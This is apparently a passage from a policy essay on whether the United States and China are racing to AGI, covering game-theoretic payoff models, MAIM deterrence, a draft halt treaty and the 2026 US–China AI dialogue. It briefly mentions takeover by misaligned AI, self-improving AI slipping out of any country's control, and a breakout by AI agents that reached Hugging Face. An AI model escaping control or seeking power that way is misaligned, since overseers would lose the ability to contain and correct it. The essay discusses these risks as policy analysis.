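Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, model the choice facing two countries as a simple game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Each country develops AGI either at a baseline speed or faster, with less attention to risk. The first to develop it receives $A$ and the other receives a smaller amount, $B$. If either accelerates, both lose $c$ because of the extra danger.

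When both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. Accelerating against a rival that stays at the baseline therefore pays when

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

Suppose that $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.3$, so that the left side is 16. These are one country's average payoffs for two sizes of the shared cost:

| Own speed / rival's speed | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
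|---|---|---|
| Baseline / baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated / baseline | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline / accelerated | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerated / accelerated | 50 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, a country gains by accelerating only when its rival accelerates too. The outcome is then equally stable whether both accelerate or both stay slow, so the countries need a way to show each other that they are staying slow.

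In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, danger never discourages a country from following a rival, because the first country to accelerate has already exposed both to the full risk. The model assumes that a race is already under way, which helps to explain why its result is more pessimistic. It also predicts that smaller disasters will not work as warnings, because they do not reduce what the winner stands to gain.

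Abraham and colleagues recognise that two countries accelerating might be more dangerous than one. If the second country's acceleration added more than 16 to the cost in this example, that country would do better to stay slow even after its rival had sped up. The result therefore depends a good deal on how much danger a second reckless project adds, as does the argument about independent projects.

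A repeated version of the game adds the money that AI earns before AGI arrives. If $p$ is the chance that a round ends without AGI, there are on average $p/(1-p)$ rounds of such earnings. Let $C$ be what a country earns in each of them when both stay slow, and $F$ what it earns if it accelerates alone. Staying slow is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\big[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\big] < C - F$$

With a cost of 30 and $p = 0.9$, the left side is about −1.6, so a country that earned more than 1.6 extra per round by accelerating would keep doing so, even though the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Commercial revenue on the scale that AI developers now earn could easily be enough. The calculation assumes that countries never respond to each other's past choices. If each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, holding back can be stable in more cases, but only if each can detect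 what the other is doing.

### Whether racing serves anyone

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. They list five kinds of catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first. Preventing the others also takes treaties, laws and public debate, and a race would leave less time for these.

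AI could also upset nuclear deterrence, which works because no country can destroy all of another's weapons in a first strike. If a country believed a rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, it might fear losing them and be quicker to use its weapons in a crisis, even if the belief were wrong.

Much current safety research would also become less useful. A test that finds a dangerous ability helps only if the developer can then stop, and a country determined to be first may not allow that.

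Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals. A country with much better AI than today's might dominate one with today's AI, but not one whose AI was only slightly behind its own. The rival could keep up by stealing models, or sabotage the leader's data centres if the leader got too far ahead. Rapid self-improvement by AI would also make it more likely that no country stayed in control.

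They sum this up by changing the payoffs in a simple game. If neither country races, each gets 3. A country that races alone gets 3, instead of the 4 that supporters of racing might expect, and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 1 instead of 2. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but the payoffs alone give neither country a reason to hold back. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

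The argument therefore needs another step, that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. Let the chance that the rival races be $q_1$ if the country races and $q_0$ if it doesn't. With these payoffs, holding back is better when

$$3(1 - q_0) > 3 - 2q_1, \quad \text{or} \quad q_0 < \tfrac{2}{3}q_1$$

If China would be 90% likely to race in response to American racing, the United States does better by holding back as long as that would lower the probability below 60%, but not if China is nearly certain to race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on the near-certain case because they think it unrealistic, and they also expect cooperation to have other benefits. The dispute is largely about China's intentions and how much American choices affect them.

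### Is China racing?

The public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weak. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But a government that wanted to surprise its rival would have good reason not to talk about its plans.

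The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition lacks the finish line that a race needs. A country could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival, which few politicians who talk about winning would openly propose. They also argue that a lead erodes, citing Anthropic's report that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's.

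They accept that self-improving AI could make a lead last, but expect returns to diminish and competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. This is the weakest part of their case, because even a short delay lets the gap in capability grow, and METR has since found a large speed-up at Anthropic. Even so, a lasting lead need not be decisive. And if both governments believe they are in a race, each will see the other's spending as proof of it, even if there was no race at the start.

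### Sabotage, a halt or an international plan

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) proposed a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, no state would try to build superintelligence for its own advantage, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres.

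Under deterrence, each state would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, and would rely on its spies instead of agreed inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see several ways this could fail. If developers became good at stopping cyberattacks, the only remaining threat would be missiles. A state might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous model was being trained there. Deterrence also works only if every government believes in it. And as algorithms and chips improve, developers may no longer need large data centres that a rival can find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could gain time but would probably not last.

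MIRI's governance researchers published a different proposal in November 2025, a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more dangerous AI. The treaty would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 required. Member states would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities, where inspectors could check the chips' location and how they are being used. An H100 does roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years at full speed to reach the training limit, and longer in practice.

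The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would undermine the limit. If they made training three times as efficient each year, $10^{24}$ operations would achieve after five years what takes about 240 times as many today. But detecting a few researchers with a new idea is much harder for inspectors than counting chips. The coalition could also fail if a member hid chips, a country outside it carried on, or the two leading governments disagreed about when to lift the halt.

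The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Rendall and colleagues group it with proposals for international restrictions on superintelligence or a moratorium on frontier AI. Governments acting together would therefore make the main decisions, rather than individual states threatening sabotage. The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* relies instead on a single American company. Inspectors would have to verify that states kept to the restrictions. Rendall and colleagues question whether anyone could verify any such agreement and whether states would accept the monitoring required. In the long run, they expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

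Others would go further and give advanced AI research to a single international project. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Such a project would end the race between states if they all joined and kept their promises, but Forethought's question about concentrated power would then apply to the whole world. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety could succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, because whoever builds superintelligence first would then know more about aligning it.

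### The dialogue between the United States and China

The two governments have started with something closer to that modest option. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

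US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the US and China are setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said they also expect to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

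Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It would go further than the understanding that Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a machine's recommendation in seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

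A warning channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. An example of such an accident is a breakout by AI agents like the one that reached Hugging Face. Shared testing methods might also make a later agreement easier to verify. But none of the aims Bessent listed would limit how capable AI becomes or how fast, and in Shenzhen Trump repeated that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.
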